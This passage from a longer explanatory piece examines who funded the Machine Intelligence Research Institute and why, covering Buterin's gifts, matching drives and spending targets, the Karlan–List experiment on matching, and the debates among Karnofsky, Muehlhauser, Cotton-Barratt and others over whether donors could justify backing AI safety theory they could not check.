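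There is no record of why he chose MIRI. MIRI thanked him in its announcements but did not quote him. It described the 2021 gift as a surprise, so he had apparently not discussed it with the staff first. The gift was unlikely to be a whim, since he had already given MIRI what it put at over $1 million.

Buterin has said more about another recipient, the Future of Life Institute, to which he gave SHIB in the same month. He criticised the institute in a post on X on 13 March 2026. According to BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*, he had expected it to get no more than $10–25 million for the coins, but it got about $500 million. He said it had since moved from a broad programme on threats to human survival towards cultural and political campaigning about AI.

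*Vitalik Warns of 'Authoritarian' Outcomes in AI Lobbying* (2026) reports his complaint that this differed greatly from the technical plan the institute had first shown him. He also thought safeguards built into AI models and biological synthesis tools were too fragile to rely on. According to a summary of his view by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, enforcing such restrictions politically could end in a ban on open-source AI. He supports some of the institute's recent work but prefers to fund openly available defensive technology, such as secure hardware and pandemic detection systems.

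In the post, he measures the Future of Life Institute's later conduct against its plan, so he seems to have judged it by that plan. He also prefers technical work to political campaigns. If he thought about MIRI in the same way, a programme of mathematics would have appealed to him even without proof that it would make an AI safe. This is a guess, because he was writing about a different organisation, five years after the gift and in the middle of a disagreement.

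Buterin objects to some regulation, but not all of it. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* reports that in December 2026 he argued for international oversight, open access to models and cryptographic checks. He was responding to a proposal that one supposedly safe company should gain a decisive lead over its rivals.

Buterin's total on MIRI's list, excluding the 2021 gift, is $1,033,057, which matches the "over $1M" that MIRI said he had given before that gift. He has therefore given MIRI little or nothing under his own name since May 2021, and he hasn't said whether MIRI's turn to public campaigning is the reason.

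## How did the fundraisers work, and who gave?

Buterin's December 2017 gift arrived during one of MIRI's public fundraising drives. In 2015, these drives brought in about two-thirds of MIRI's non-grant funding. In the early drives, a rich supporter or a group of regular donors usually matched other people's gifts. From 2015, MIRI told donors what it would do with different sums.

Dashes in the table mark missing figures. For matched drives, the target is generally the most the matching donors offered to add, and the sum raised includes their money unless otherwise noted.

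| Drive | Backer | Terms | Target | Raised | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2005–06 | Thiel | One-to-one match | $100,000 | About $200,000 | – |
| From May 2007 | Thiel and others | Match, with a bonus for a fast start | $400,000 | Perhaps $270,000 | – |
| Early 2010 | Several donors | One-to-one match | $100,000 | At least $88,160 before matching | – |
| Winter 2010–11 | Tallinn and Evans | One-to-one match | $125,000 | $250,000 | – |
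| Summer 2011 | 19 named supporters | One-to-one match | $125,000 | – | – |
| Winter 2013–14 | Thiel | One-to-one match; three-to-one for new large donors | $250,000 | $333,000–500,000 | – |
| May 2014 | Silicon Valley giving day | One-day event for many charities | – | – | – |
| Summer 2015 | None | Five spending targets | $250,000 to $6 million | $631,957 | 263 |
| Autumn 2016 | None | Three spending targets | $750,000 to $1.25 million | $589,248 | 251 |
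| December 2017 | Three poker players | Three spending targets and a one-to-one match of up to $300,000 | $625,000 to $1.25 million | $2,504,625 | 358 |

Timelines Wiki records Thiel's first match as a success, which implies a total of about $200,000. The early 2010 drive was still $11,840 short on its last day, according to an appeal that the science blogger Khan (2010) shared in *Singularity Institute Research Challenge*. A year later, MIRI announced that donors had used all of Tallinn and Evans's matching offer.

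The result of the 2007 drive is uncertain. In the appeal, which Fight Aging! quotes, Thiel pledged $200,000 and promised $50,000 more if half of the challenge was met within 45 days. One LessWrong reader later recalled that the drive had not reached the halfway point by its deadline, and another remembered a total of about $270,000. The tax filing lists only $125,000 from Thiel for 2007. He may have paid the rest later, but the lower figure is consistent with the drive falling short.

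### What did each side get from a match?

A match makes a small donor's gift seem to count double. It gives the charity a deadline and a progress bar, which give people a reason to donate now. The large donor can attract other people's money and learn whether others believe in the cause enough to donate.

That information appeals to someone who can't judge the research. A LessWrong reader guessed that Thiel had used the 2007 drive to measure popular support, and that its poor result probably led him to give less afterward. If so, the effect didn't last, because he gave $250,000 in the year before February 2011.

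Thiel's terms varied with the kind of support he wanted. At his "Breakthrough Philanthropy" event in December 2010, his foundation matched up to $1,000 per guest for each organisation, Xconomy reported. The per-person limit rewarded groups with many supporters, since one rich donor could not use up the offer. With about 200 guests, each of the eight groups could get at most about $200,000 from Thiel this way.

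In the winter of 2013, Thiel tried to attract larger donors. According to MIRI, he added three dollars for every dollar from anyone who had previously given less than $5,000 in total and now gave or pledged at least that much. A gift of $4,999 from such a donor would bring MIRI $9,998, but one more dollar would raise that to $20,000. Money from an employer's matching scheme counted towards the threshold, so a donor whose employer matched gifts dollar for dollar could bring MIRI the same $20,000 by giving $2,500. MIRI expected to need many gifts of this kind to use all of Thiel's $250,000. It did use it all, and seventeen new donors giving $5,000 each would have been enough.

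### Would the matchers have given anyway?

During the 2011 summer drive, LessWrong readers argued about whether matching donors would really hold back their money if others didn't give. The drive's 19 backers included Edwin Evans, Rick Schwall, the PayPal co-founder Luke Nosek and Clippy, a LessWrong user who posed as an AI devoted to paperclips. One reader asked what the backers would do with any unmatched money, and whether they had signed an agreement to spend it on a giant party. The reader doubted that these regular supporters had money they would give only if strangers gave the same amount.

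A reader who had pledged $1,100 to the match took up the idea. If the drive reached only 80% of its goal, the reader would give 80% of the money, ask Microsoft to match it, and spend the rest on a party, a plan the reader called "totally non-binding". The pledge made up less than 1% of the matching money, so it is weak evidence of what the other backers would have done.

Another reader answered with a small economic model. In it, a donor values giving x dollars at ∛x, because each extra dollar helps the institute less than the one before, and values spending x dollars on themselves at x. If every dollar brings in a second one, the value of the gift rises to ∛(2x). The donor should give until another dollar would do as much good spent on themselves, so with a match this donor would give √2 times as much, or about 41% more.

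However, a match makes the matcher's dollar go further only if other donors give because of it, and makes theirs go further only if the matcher would otherwise keep the money. If both are true, each side can truthfully say that its dollar brought in two. If neither is true, the institute would have received the same two dollars without a match.

MIRI settled much of the argument in July 2015, when it announced in *Grants and fundraisers* that most of its large donors were happy to give whether or not it raised matching funds. Soares (2015) explained that in the drive that followed, the people who would normally have provided a match gave directly. Thiel may have been an exception in 2007, if he really did hold back part of his pledge.

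Even a sincere matching offer doesn't make an individual's gift bring in more money if the drive is sure to use up the match. In December 2017 three poker players matched gifts to MIRI up to $300,000. Donors reached that limit within two weeks, and by the end of the month people other than the players had given $2.2 million, more than seven times the limit. The early donors couldn't have known it, but each of their gifts almost certainly added nothing to what the players paid, because other gifts would have used up the match without it.

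### Does matching bring in more money?

The best-known test is a field experiment by Karlan and List (2007), reported in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* They worked with a liberal American civil liberties nonprofit, which wrote to 50,083 past donors in August 2005. The mailing went to everyone who had given since 1991, except those who had ever given more than $1,000 or had asked not to be contacted. A random third received an ordinary appeal. The rest received the same letter with an added paragraph in which a "concerned fellow member" offered to match their gifts.

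Karlan and List also varied the offer at random. The member would add one, two or three dollars for each dollar given, up to $25,000, $50,000, $100,000 or an unstated limit.

| Letter | Share who gave | Average raised per letter, without the match |
|---|---|---|
| No match | 1.8% | $0.81 |
| One-to-one | 2.1% | $0.94 |
| Two-to-one | 2.3% | $1.03 |
| Three-to-one | 2.3% | $0.94 |

Together, the match letters raised 19% more per letter than the ordinary appeal. Donors who received a match letter gave slightly less on average, $43.87 compared with $45.54, so the extra money came from more people giving. The differences between the three match ratios were too small to distinguish from chance, and the size of the limit didn't matter either.

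These figures are much less impressive from the matcher's side. With the one-to-one offer, the matcher paid 94 cents per letter, and other people gave about 12 cents more than they would have without it. Each matching dollar therefore drew roughly 13 cents of new money. At three-to-one, it drew only about 4 cents. The estimate for any single ratio is imprecise, but even a much larger effect would fall far short of a doubling. At 13 cents per dollar, Tallinn and Evans's $125,000 would have drawn about $16,000 of new money for the institute.

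MIRI's donors were quite different from the people in this experiment, most of whom were over 65. The match raised giving by 55% in states that had voted for George W. Bush but had almost no effect elsewhere, and Karlan and List could only guess why. They also did not test an offer like Thiel's in 2013, in which the better ratio began at $5,000. That offer gave a donor who was ready to give $3,000 a strong reason to give $5,000 instead, but the experiment left out such large donors.

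Karlan and List suggest that a match may work partly by reassuring people that a charity is credible. If so, MIRI's small donors would take Thiel's offer as a sign that a successful investor had found the institute sound, and Thiel would take their gifts as a sign that well-informed enthusiasts thought so too. Both could become more confident without anyone having assessed the research.

### Why did MIRI switch to spending targets?

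MIRI dropped matching from its 2015 summer drive. Besides the attitude of its large donors, it mentioned doubts about matching from GiveWell and Ben Kuhn, a writer on effective altruism. It also thought matching drew attention to the dealings between large and small donors instead of the work the money could pay for.

It was a good time to experiment because MIRI had just won $299,310, including $250,000 for MIRI's own research, from a Future of Life Institute grant programme funded by Elon Musk. McCaleb's gift and the payments from the sale of the Singularity Summit had also strengthened its finances.

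In announcing the drive, MIRI (2015) said it would let donors "collectively decide how quickly we develop as an organization". Soares set out what each level of funding would buy:

| Target | What MIRI planned to do |
|---|---|
| $250,000 | Hire one to three researchers, in addition to three already there and two about to start |
| $500,000 | Grow to ten core researchers within the year, and perhaps hire specialists in type theory, a field between mathematics and computer science |
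| $1.5 million | Recruit leading mathematicians from around the world and offer more competitive jobs |
| $3 million | Improve equipment, hold specialised conferences and programming tournaments, and extend its runway |
| $6 million | Start a second research team that would approach the problem from another angle |

One reader of the appeal welcomed this method because it made clearer what a gift would do. Donors could now influence how fast MIRI grew, but they would have had to raise $6 million to add a different line of research.

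The targets also let donors check whether MIRI was following its plans, even if they knew no mathematics. The drive raised $631,957, enough to fund the plan to have ten core researchers within the year. By September 2016 MIRI had seven technical research staff and two more due to join, just short of its goal. But the targets described staff and activities, not the results the new researchers should produce, so they didn't help donors judge whether the research was making AI safer.

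The 2015 drive was the largest MIRI had run. This doesn't show that targets work better than matching, because the would-be matchers' own gifts were part of the total, and AI safety had received far more public attention that year than ever before. Karlan and List do cite some evidence for the general idea, from earlier field experiments in which charities announced that a large donor had already given unconditionally. In one of them, more of this "seed money" sharply raised both the share of people who gave and the size of their gifts.

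In 2016 MIRI again set targets without a match, and it fell about $161,000 short of the lowest one, $750,000. Gifts in November and December made up the difference. One supporter in India, who gave $135 two days after the deadline, was dismayed to have missed it, which suggests that a deadline could matter to donors even when no matching money depended on it.

### Who paid in 2017?

MIRI's December 2017 fundraiser brought in more than four times as much as the previous one, but the number of donors rose by only 43%. MIRI published enough detail to show where most of the money came from.

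| Source | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Vitalik Buterin | $763,970 | 30.5% |
| Christian Calderon | $367,575 | 14.7% |
| The poker players' match | $300,000 | 12.0% |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $100,000 | 4.0% |
| Marius van Voorden | $59,251 | 2.4% |
| 42 donors who gave $5,000–50,000 | $631,595 | 25.2% |
| 75 donors who gave $500–5,000 | $113,556 | 4.5% |
| Everything else | $168,678 | 6.7% |

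Buterin, Calderon and the poker players gave 57% of the money. People who gave less than $5,000 supplied about 11%, if the categories do not overlap and everything in the last row came from them.

The true figure must be lower. About 237 donors remain after subtracting those in the other rows, and if each gave less than $500, together they gave at most about $118,500. At least $50,000 of the last row must therefore have come from elsewhere. It may have come from a large gift that MIRI didn't list, or from employers, since donors who used their employers' matching schemes brought in over $100,000 that month. With this correction, the 87% of donors who gave less than $5,000 contributed at most about 9% of the total. The average gift was about $7,000, but more than half of the donors gave less than $500.

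Buterin gave near the end of the month, after the players' matching offer had run out, so he wasn't responding to the match. Donors other than the five named sources alone gave about $914,000, more than the $850,000 that MIRI said would put it on track to fund its planned expansion. Most of the $914,000 came from the 42 donors in the $5,000–50,000 bracket, who gave an average of about $15,000 each.

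### What did small donors add besides money?

American tax law gives charities a reason to want many small gifts. To remain a public charity, an organization normally has to show that at least a third of its support over several years comes from the public. One person's gifts count towards that third only up to 2% of the charity's total support. In the 2011 debate, a reader quoted the Singularity Institute as saying that it was running short of public support and that small gifts would let it accept more from its major supporters.

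Suppose that three rich donors give $400,000 each and many small donors give $300,000 between them. The total is $1.5 million, so only $30,000 from each rich donor counts. Public support comes to $390,000, or 26%, which is below the one-third threshold. About $160,000 more from small donors would lift it above a third. A charity with as little as 10% can still qualify if it meets other conditions, but small gifts can be worth more than their face value to a charity below the threshold. This also gives large donors a reason to offer a match, even if they would have given the same amount without one.

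Regular supporters also made planning easier, because MIRI could more safely hire a researcher on money it expected to receive every year. A single cryptocurrency investor could double a year's income or give nothing. When MIRI set its targets for the 2017 drive, it assumed that about a third of its ordinary gifts up to the start of 2019 would arrive during the drive, roughly in line with earlier years. It left out large surprise gifts because it thought relying on them was unwise. Thiel's 2013 match encouraged regular giving by counting six months of pledged monthly gifts at once.

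Donors on LessWrong often announced what they had given. In the summer of 2011, one reader gave $5,100, the whole balance of a bank account, and another gave a thousand dollars times π, divided by three. One reader was uncomfortable with the donation page's suggested gift of $1,000. Another, who had donated anyway, said the artificial urgency made them wary of "dark arts", the forum's name for manipulative persuasion. These threads showed newcomers that intelligent people took the cause seriously enough to pay for it, though people who had decided not to give had less reason to post.

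The same community provided staff and larger donors. MIRI's list of contributors includes Nate Soares, Patrick LaVictoire, Sam Eisenstat, Jesse Liptrap and Nick Tarleton, who have all worked for it as researchers or engineers. MIRI credits these five with about $212,000, including matching money. According to Timelines Wiki, at least four of MIRI's major donors in 2013 first came across it through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that Yudkowsky published free online. A fundraiser that raised little from newcomers could still help MIRI years later, if one of them became rich or joined the staff.

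### The donors in the middle

Loren Merritt, Edwin Evans, Richard Schwall and Blake Borgeson have each given between about $510,000 and $750,000, more than almost anyone else in the community but far less than Buterin or the anonymous investors. Together they have given $2.47 million, about 50% more than Thiel and nearly as much as the December 2017 fundraiser raised.

Merritt developed x264, a widely used program for compressing video. Evans was running a mobile software start-up when he and Tallinn offered their match in 2010, and the institute already called him a long-time donor. MIRI now describes him as a co-founder of Linc Global. He and Schwall were also among the 19 backers of the next summer's match. Schwall finances his own small charity, Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens.

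Borgeson gave more irregularly, and the $300,000 he gave in 2016 makes up well over half of his total. He also supports the Topos Institute, which develops category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, and its uses in science and computing. Topos Institute's *Supporters* also lists Tallinn and McCaleb among its major donors. These three may like foundational mathematics and expect it to prove useful, in which case MIRI's lack of practical results would have put them off less than most people. This seems to be only part of the explanation, since Tallinn said in 2011 that he knew little about MIRI's research output.

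Three of the four have continued to give. Since MIRI published an earlier version of the contributor list, which already included Buterin's gift of May 2021, Borgeson's total has grown by $160,000, Schwall's by $100,000 and Evans's by about $75,000. Some of this may be matching money that MIRI credited to them. Merritt's total has not changed. MIRI thanked Borgeson and Evans after its 2025 fundraiser. As board members, these two could learn much more about MIRI's plans and finances than readers of its appeals. But they also had closer ties to the staff, so their continued giving is weaker evidence that an impartial observer would have approved of the work.

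The poker players Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley had a more distant connection to MIRI. They worked with Raising for Effective Giving (REG), a charity that encourages poker players to give to causes it considers especially effective. In December 2017 they offered to match gifts to ten organisations, including GiveDirectly, which sends cash to people in extreme poverty, and the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat. The offer raised $4.5 million for the ten in less than three weeks, including the matching funds.

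Spreading a match over ten charities makes it more useful to other donors. Even if the players would have given away all the money anyway, donors could still affect how much of it each charity received. The players also didn't have to decide alone whether theorems about ideal reasoners would do more good than cash transfers, because they left part of that decision to whoever gave during the month.

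MIRI lists REG's own total as $204,167, less than the $300,000 that the three players added in that one month, and doesn't list any of the players by name. MIRI includes the matching funds a donor attracted in that donor's total, so it may have credited the players' money to the people whose gifts they matched.

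## What reasons did community donors give for backing theory they could not check?

Most MIRI donors never publicly explained why they gave. The few who did usually admitted that they could not fully judge the research. They gave because of the danger it addressed, the state of the field or their opinion of the staff. Two outside reviewers, Karnofsky in 2012 and Open Philanthropy in 2016, had doubts about MIRI.

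### Who explained their gifts?

*Why I'm donating to MIRI this year* (Cotton-Barratt, 2016) gives the most careful explanation. Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford-trained mathematician, worked for a charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and had never given to MIRI before. He had read a fraction of its papers, talked with its researchers several times over about three years, and knew some of the staff personally. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's former director, commented that he had also given that year, for strikingly similar reasons. By then he worked at Open Philanthropy, but he had played no part in its grant to MIRI.

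Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a blog on rationality, gave MIRI $10,000 in the winter of 2017. He thought it was the best place to donate "by a wide margin". He counted several of its staff as friends, had once run a strategy meeting for them, and had met his wife through the rationalist community. He disclosed these ties and warned that they might have affected his judgment.

Ben Hoskin compared AI safety groups' yearly output with their budgets, much as a financial analyst compares companies. He wrote *2017 AI risk literature review and charity* for people who had already decided to focus on AI risk, and it does not compare that cause with others. Hoskin had been a summer fellow at the Singularity Institute and had friends at MIRI and most of the other groups he covered.

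Brandon Reinhart, the LessWrong reader who went through the institute's tax filings in *SIAI*, had the fewest ties to it. He had no connection with the institute and had not given before, though he had already pledged to pay for one person's place at its rationality camp. He checked what an outsider could, the accounts and the Singularity Summit, and liked what he found enough to give more than he had pledged. He left open how donors would "verify the value of SIAI core research work".

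These writers are a poor sample of MIRI's donors. In its January 2018 newsletter, republished by the Future of Life Institute, MIRI reported 341 donors to that winter's drive, slightly fewer than the final total. The newsletter links to four recent posts that recommended MIRI, and two of the people behind them, Daniel Dewey and Nick Beckstead, were professional grantmakers at Open Philanthropy. MIRI also chose which posts to advertise. Someone who writes a long essay about a donation has probably thought about it more than most donors, and is probably happier with it.

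People who decide against giving rarely write about it. In the 2011 LessWrong discussion *GiveWell.org interviews SIAI*, however, a reader who had given the institute only £10 said that it kept its work secret, so supporters had "absolutely no idea what the actual effect of donation is".

### Do high stakes justify long odds?

Mowshowitz started from the view that people would probably build machines much smarter than themselves, that such machines would by default destroy everything of value, and that the world was spending far too little on preventing this. A smaller donor, William, wrote on the fundraising page *Join William to support Machine Intelligence Research Institute* that he gave because one of the best forecasters he knew put the chance of an AI takeover this century at about 35%, and MIRI's work might reduce it.

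Like Tallinn's premises, this is a reason for somebody to work on the problem. William used the word "may" for everything that a donor to MIRI would need to check.

Some supporters argued that being unable to check the theory hardly mattered, because with enough at stake even a tiny chance of helping would be worth the money. In *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Muehlhauser quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate of how many future lives could be at stake. If a billion people can live on Earth at a time, and the planet stays habitable for another billion years, there is room for about 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each.

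Suppose another charity can save a life for $3,000, so that $1,000 saves a third of a life. If preventing extinction would save 10¹⁶ lives, $1,000 for MIRI does more good as long as it raises humanity's chance of survival by more than one part in 30 quadrillion. No donor can tell whether a gift has an effect that small, or rule out an equally small effect in the wrong direction.

Philosophers call the trouble with this kind of reasoning "Pascal's mugging". Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that even a small chance of an infinite reward is enough reason to believe in God. Yudkowsky later imagined a mugger who exploits people who think this way. Suppose a stranger asks for $5 and promises to use secret powers to save a trillion lives. The same $5 given to the other charity would save one six-hundredth of a life. Someone who multiplies chances by outcomes should pay the stranger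 if they think there is more than one chance in 600 trillion that the stranger is honest. If they think the chance is lower, the stranger can still get the money by promising to save enough additional people.

In February 2011, Karnofsky told the institute's staff that some people had said he did not need to believe in the team, because the project was worthwhile even if its chance of success was infinitesimal. According to his notes, the staff agreed with him that this was a bad argument and said, "Others may invoke Pascal's Mugging on our behalf but we don't." In 2012, Muehlhauser likewise said the institute argued that the chance of success was not tiny.

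This answer made the donors' position harder. If tiny odds are not enough, a donor needs some reason to think the research has a fair chance of helping, and donors could not check whether it did. Karnofsky made a similar point in response to Muehlhauser's reply. He thought Muehlhauser had shown how much good it would do to handle AI well, but not how likely a donor was to be able to help. In a discussion on GiveWell's blog, he said he had heard many ideas for directly reducing threats to human survival, and none had convinced him that it would do more for survival than everyday good works.

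The objection does not apply to every donor who cared about the stakes. Someone who thought MIRI had a one in a thousand chance of making an important difference was taking an ordinary gamble, like buying fire insurance. Mowshowitz was in this position, since he thought MIRI's work was excellent. But his optimism came from his own reading and from private information about the staff, and other donors could not arrive at it by calculating how much was at stake.

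### Why did Karnofsky advise against giving?

After readers repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the institute, Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend donating to it. He had earlier assumed that he knew too little to judge the institute's arguments, but after long discussions with its supporters he concluded that his doubts were not mistakes due to a lack of expertise.

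Karnofsky imagined that the institute had built an extremely powerful AI and had a formal argument that its goals were safe, which a hundred of the world's most capable people had checked. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, who pointed out that cryptographers have decades of experience in proving that systems are secure, yet still discover that a proof was wrong or that its definition of security was. A wrong definition matters most for MIRI's donors, because checking the proof would not reveal it.

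He also thought the institute had ignored AI that only gives advice, the idea he had debated with Tallinn. He considered it more than 90% likely that the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

Karnofsky was just as doubtful about the organisation. He saw few publications per person, no clear measures for judging whether it had failed, and staff who spent much of their time on essays and rationality training. He found it hard to believe that Thiel shared the institute's views, since Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general. But he liked the new leadership and thought reducing threats to human survival was a promising cause.

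Muehlhauser, who had seen a draft, accepted most of the criticism of the organisation and said he had already been working on the problems. On the research, he replied that Karnofsky had misunderstood what donors were paying for. The institute wanted to assemble experts who could look at the mathematics of a proposed AI and see what it would do to things people value, rather than develop one theory and hope it stayed relevant for thirty years. He said builders would need such experts whether they made an adviser or an agent, and the experts would notice if their own work was becoming obsolete.

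This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the theory would become irrelevant, but it relies on something even harder for donors to check than the theory. An outsider can at least read a theorem, but has no good way to measure how well a team can foresee the consequences of machines that do not exist. Muehlhauser agreed that the institute should test itself where it could, though he noted that a forecast thirty years ahead gives very slow feedback. He thought commercial products, which Karnofsky had suggested as a test, would distract the institute from its mission.

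Two readers announced gifts under Muehlhauser's reply, one of $3,000 and the other of $1,100. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique*, a discussion of the section on the organisation, one reader called the critique very persuasive, while another thought it mostly repeated what people on the forum already believed.

### Was the research worth one graduate student?

By 2016 donors had a mathematical programme to judge, and Open Philanthropy had published an unusually detailed review of it. MIRI submitted five results from the previous eighteen months that it considered noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour results by newer staff, because it wanted to know what further hires might achieve. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers read each of the four written papers, and the advisers and staff later met for a day to compare impressions.

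In Open Philanthropy's summary, the advisers considered the combined output comparable to what one might expect of "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student over the course of 1-3 years". They thought a supervised student would have produced substantially more.

Cotton-Barratt called this assessment of MIRI's progress quite unfair. He thought that much of the value lay in turning a vague worry into a precise problem, and that the solution is then sometimes not technically hard. Reviewers who look for difficult proofs will miss that kind of work. He particularly admired a paper that gave a theoretical foundation for classical game theory. That paper was not among the five, perhaps because one of its authors also advised Open Philanthropy.

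He also questioned the remark about supervision, because a student in an established field can make quick progress by filling in details, while someone founding a new field cannot. He knew Oxford's doctoral students in mathematics and found it plausible that the output matched that of the most talented of them, but he thought the wording suggested someone much weaker. He did agree that MIRI often wrote unclearly and that supervision might have helped with that.

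There are other reasons to treat the comparison with caution. The selection of five results leaned towards work by newer staff, so it did not represent everything MIRI had done. It included logical induction, which no outside reviewer saw because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted it kept confidential. One academic reviewer considered another of the five results, a paper on computer-checked proofs, technically impressive.

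Cotton-Barratt's defence is mostly about how much progress MIRI had made. Open Philanthropy's more serious doubt was whether progress on these problems would make AI safer at all, and his only answer was that he sided with the more optimistic advisers. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about such questions longest, tended to be the most favourable. Open Philanthropy took this as a possible sign that the others were missing something, but someone who has worked on similar problems for years may also overvalue them.

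Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI money, for reasons that had little to do with the five results. It credited MIRI with describing in depth, as early as 2001, the problem of giving machines the right goals. It also expected MIRI to bring more researchers into the field, and thought its own verdict might be wrong. Cotton-Barratt said he did not see a big gap between his position and Open Philanthropy's. Both supported MIRI without being convinced by its agenda, although Open Philanthropy's professional staff had spent months evaluating it.

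### If no agenda is proven, why not fund several?

In 2016 Cotton-Barratt still didn't believe that MIRI's agenda was what AI safety needed. But no other agenda convinced him either, so he wanted people to pursue several at once. Work tied to ordinary machine learning was growing quickly, and MIRI's approach was becoming a smaller part of the total, so he thought an extra dollar for it was worth more than before.

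A simple model shows when this works. Suppose the value of the work on an agenda is p√m, where p is the chance that the agenda is the right one and m is its funding. An extra dollar is then worth p/(2√m).

| Agenda | Chance of being right | Present funding | Relative value of an extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 20% | $16 million | 1 |
| Unpopular, plausible | 5% | $1 million | 1 |
| Unpopular, doubtful | 0.5% | $1 million | 0.1 |

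It can make sense to give the next dollar to an unpopular agenda even if it is four times less likely to be right than a popular one, but not if it is forty times less likely. A donor who argues for variety therefore still needs a rough idea of the chance that MIRI was right, and the argument applies equally well to any other neglected approach the donor finds plausible.

Hoskin gave a related reason, that MIRI was "basically irreplaceable", since hardly anyone elsewhere would have produced its work, even among people worried about AI. But he called it a long-shot bet that MIRI's particular view of the situation was correct. Other people may leave a line of research alone because they haven't seen its value, or because it has little value.

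A reader of Mowshowitz's post suggested why MIRI might be underfunded. A funder who is unsure what to do can always pay to "build the field", which sounds safe because such a general plan can never be shown wrong. Somebody has to try a plan specific enough to fail. But MIRI's plan could fail without anyone being able to tell, at least until somebody built the machines it was meant for.

### Was MIRI short of money?

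Cotton-Barratt thought other AI safety groups had enough money but could not find enough good researchers. MIRI had people it could hire and had just missed its fundraising target. He guessed, though he was very unsure of the figure, that this made MIRI five to twenty times more attractive as a place to send money than as a place to send researchers, relative to other technical work. If he was right, MIRI could be a better use of a dollar even if its research was worth only a fifth as much per researcher.

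He raised the main objection himself, which was that MIRI might use the money to hire people who would otherwise do more important safety work elsewhere. He thought this unlikely because MIRI's mathematicians often had a different background from the one machine learning research requires. He also considered groups that trained people for the whole field, such as the Center for Applied Rationality, which had grown out of MIRI, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours. He still preferred MIRI because he thought the field lacked solid research agendas more than it lacked recruits.

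The argument in Cotton-Barratt's post was sound in the autumn of 2016, but most of it no longer applied by the end of 2017, when MIRI's net assets equalled about three and a half years of spending.

The first community donors could not have relied on it either. In February 2011 the institute's staff told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for more funding. One LessWrong reader found this disappointing. Another answered that the institute could not expand the way a health programme could, and needed money in reserve to hire the right people when they appeared. A third replied that the institute should show that such people existed, for instance by describing what its visiting fellows had achieved and which of them it could not afford to keep.

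### Would anyone else pay for long-term work?

As AI becomes more powerful, companies will want it to behave reliably and will pay for research that helps with the systems they are selling. Cotton-Barratt expected this demand to draw people towards immediate problems, so he thought charitable money could achieve more by supporting work with no immediate use.

He conceded that good solutions to short-term problems might also help with long-term ones. Open Philanthropy's staff went further. They suspected that safety research does the most good when it stays close to the newest machine learning, and they worried that MIRI had very little practical experience with it. If the staff were right, companies may have good reasons for much of what they neglect.

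Theory written for the distant future is useful only if powerful AI arrives late enough for someone to finish the theory and apply it. Cotton-Barratt spoke of AI becoming more powerful over "the coming decades". His argument is much weaker if powerful AI arrives within the twenty years that Open Philanthropy's advisers had in mind.

### How far should donors trust people who can't explain themselves?

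Cotton-Barratt did not always understand MIRI's researchers when they explained why they had chosen a problem. He took this as evidence against them, since natural and correct ideas tend to be easier to explain. But more than once they had failed to explain an idea to him and then succeeded over a year later. For example, he had once thought decision theory was almost irrelevant to AI safety, but now saw ways it could matter.

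Suppose a donor thinks an idea is as likely to be right as wrong. If the researchers can convincingly explain half of their right ideas and a fifth of their wrong ones, a failed explanation lowers the chance that the idea is right to 38%. If they explain poorly and can at first convey only 30% of their right ideas, but still a fifth of their wrong ones, it lowers the chance only to 47%. Cotton-Barratt's experience was a reason to treat MIRI's failures to explain its ideas more like the second case.

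The weakness in his argument is that the earlier ideas had never been tested. He believed they were right because he had come to agree with the researchers after years of conversation, which might happen to a thoughtful person whether or not the researchers were correct. He also remembered the ideas that eventually persuaded him, but gave no count of those that never did.

Mowshowitz believed he had tested one of MIRI's ideas, functional decision theory, in his own life, and said it had been invaluable to him in making decisions. Under this theory, a person should choose as if deciding what everyone who reasons in the same way will do. A reader objected by describing a prisoner's dilemma tournament in which players meet once, without knowing their opponents. Nearly all of them follow this kind of theory and cooperate, so a single player who betrays everyone gets the highest score. Mowshowitz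 answered that the others had still chosen well, because they aimed to do well themselves, not to beat the traitor. Even if such a theory helps people think more clearly, it may not make machines safer.

Other supporters trusted the institute because it had recognized early that AI was dangerous. One LessWrong reader had given mainly because of its past successes, without seeing a clear agenda for the future. Open Philanthropy's advisers and staff generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for having described the problem so early. Rewarding MIRI for this makes sense and may encourage others to speak up about neglected dangers. But it is a weaker reason to expect future success, since the people who notice a problem first are not always the ones who can solve it.

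A more cautious reader planned to wait until they were rich enough to ask for a few hours of Yudkowsky's time. Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had debated for much longer without coming closer to agreement, and suggested that a private conversation would give the donor emotional satisfaction more than a reliable verdict.

### Is it better to give and complain, or to withhold?

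Karnofsky thought donors who accepted his criticisms would help the institute's mission more by refusing to give, because this would give the institute a reason to improve. He suggested they put the money in a donor-advised fund, an account at another charity that holds the money until the donor recommends a recipient. Donors could encourage better organisations to form by announcing that the money was for work on threats to human survival.

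Muehlhauser answered that reforming the institute would probably be easier than replacing it, since it already had supporters, staff and years of hard lessons. He also warned that the charity holding such a fund has no duty to follow the donor's wishes. He added that improvements cost money and don't excite donors. In a comment on Karnofsky's critique, however, a reader pointed out that several of the recent improvements Muehlhauser had listed cost very little.

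Cotton-Barratt faced the same choice in 2016. Missing its fundraising target might have pushed MIRI to reconsider its research, but he considered withholding money "a fairly non-cooperative way" to bring that about. He preferred to give and tell the staff his concerns, especially because he thought MIRI was already moving towards clearer explanations of its work. He was too hopeful, as within about a year MIRI was leaving a growing share of its research unpublished, and he could no longer use his gift as leverage.

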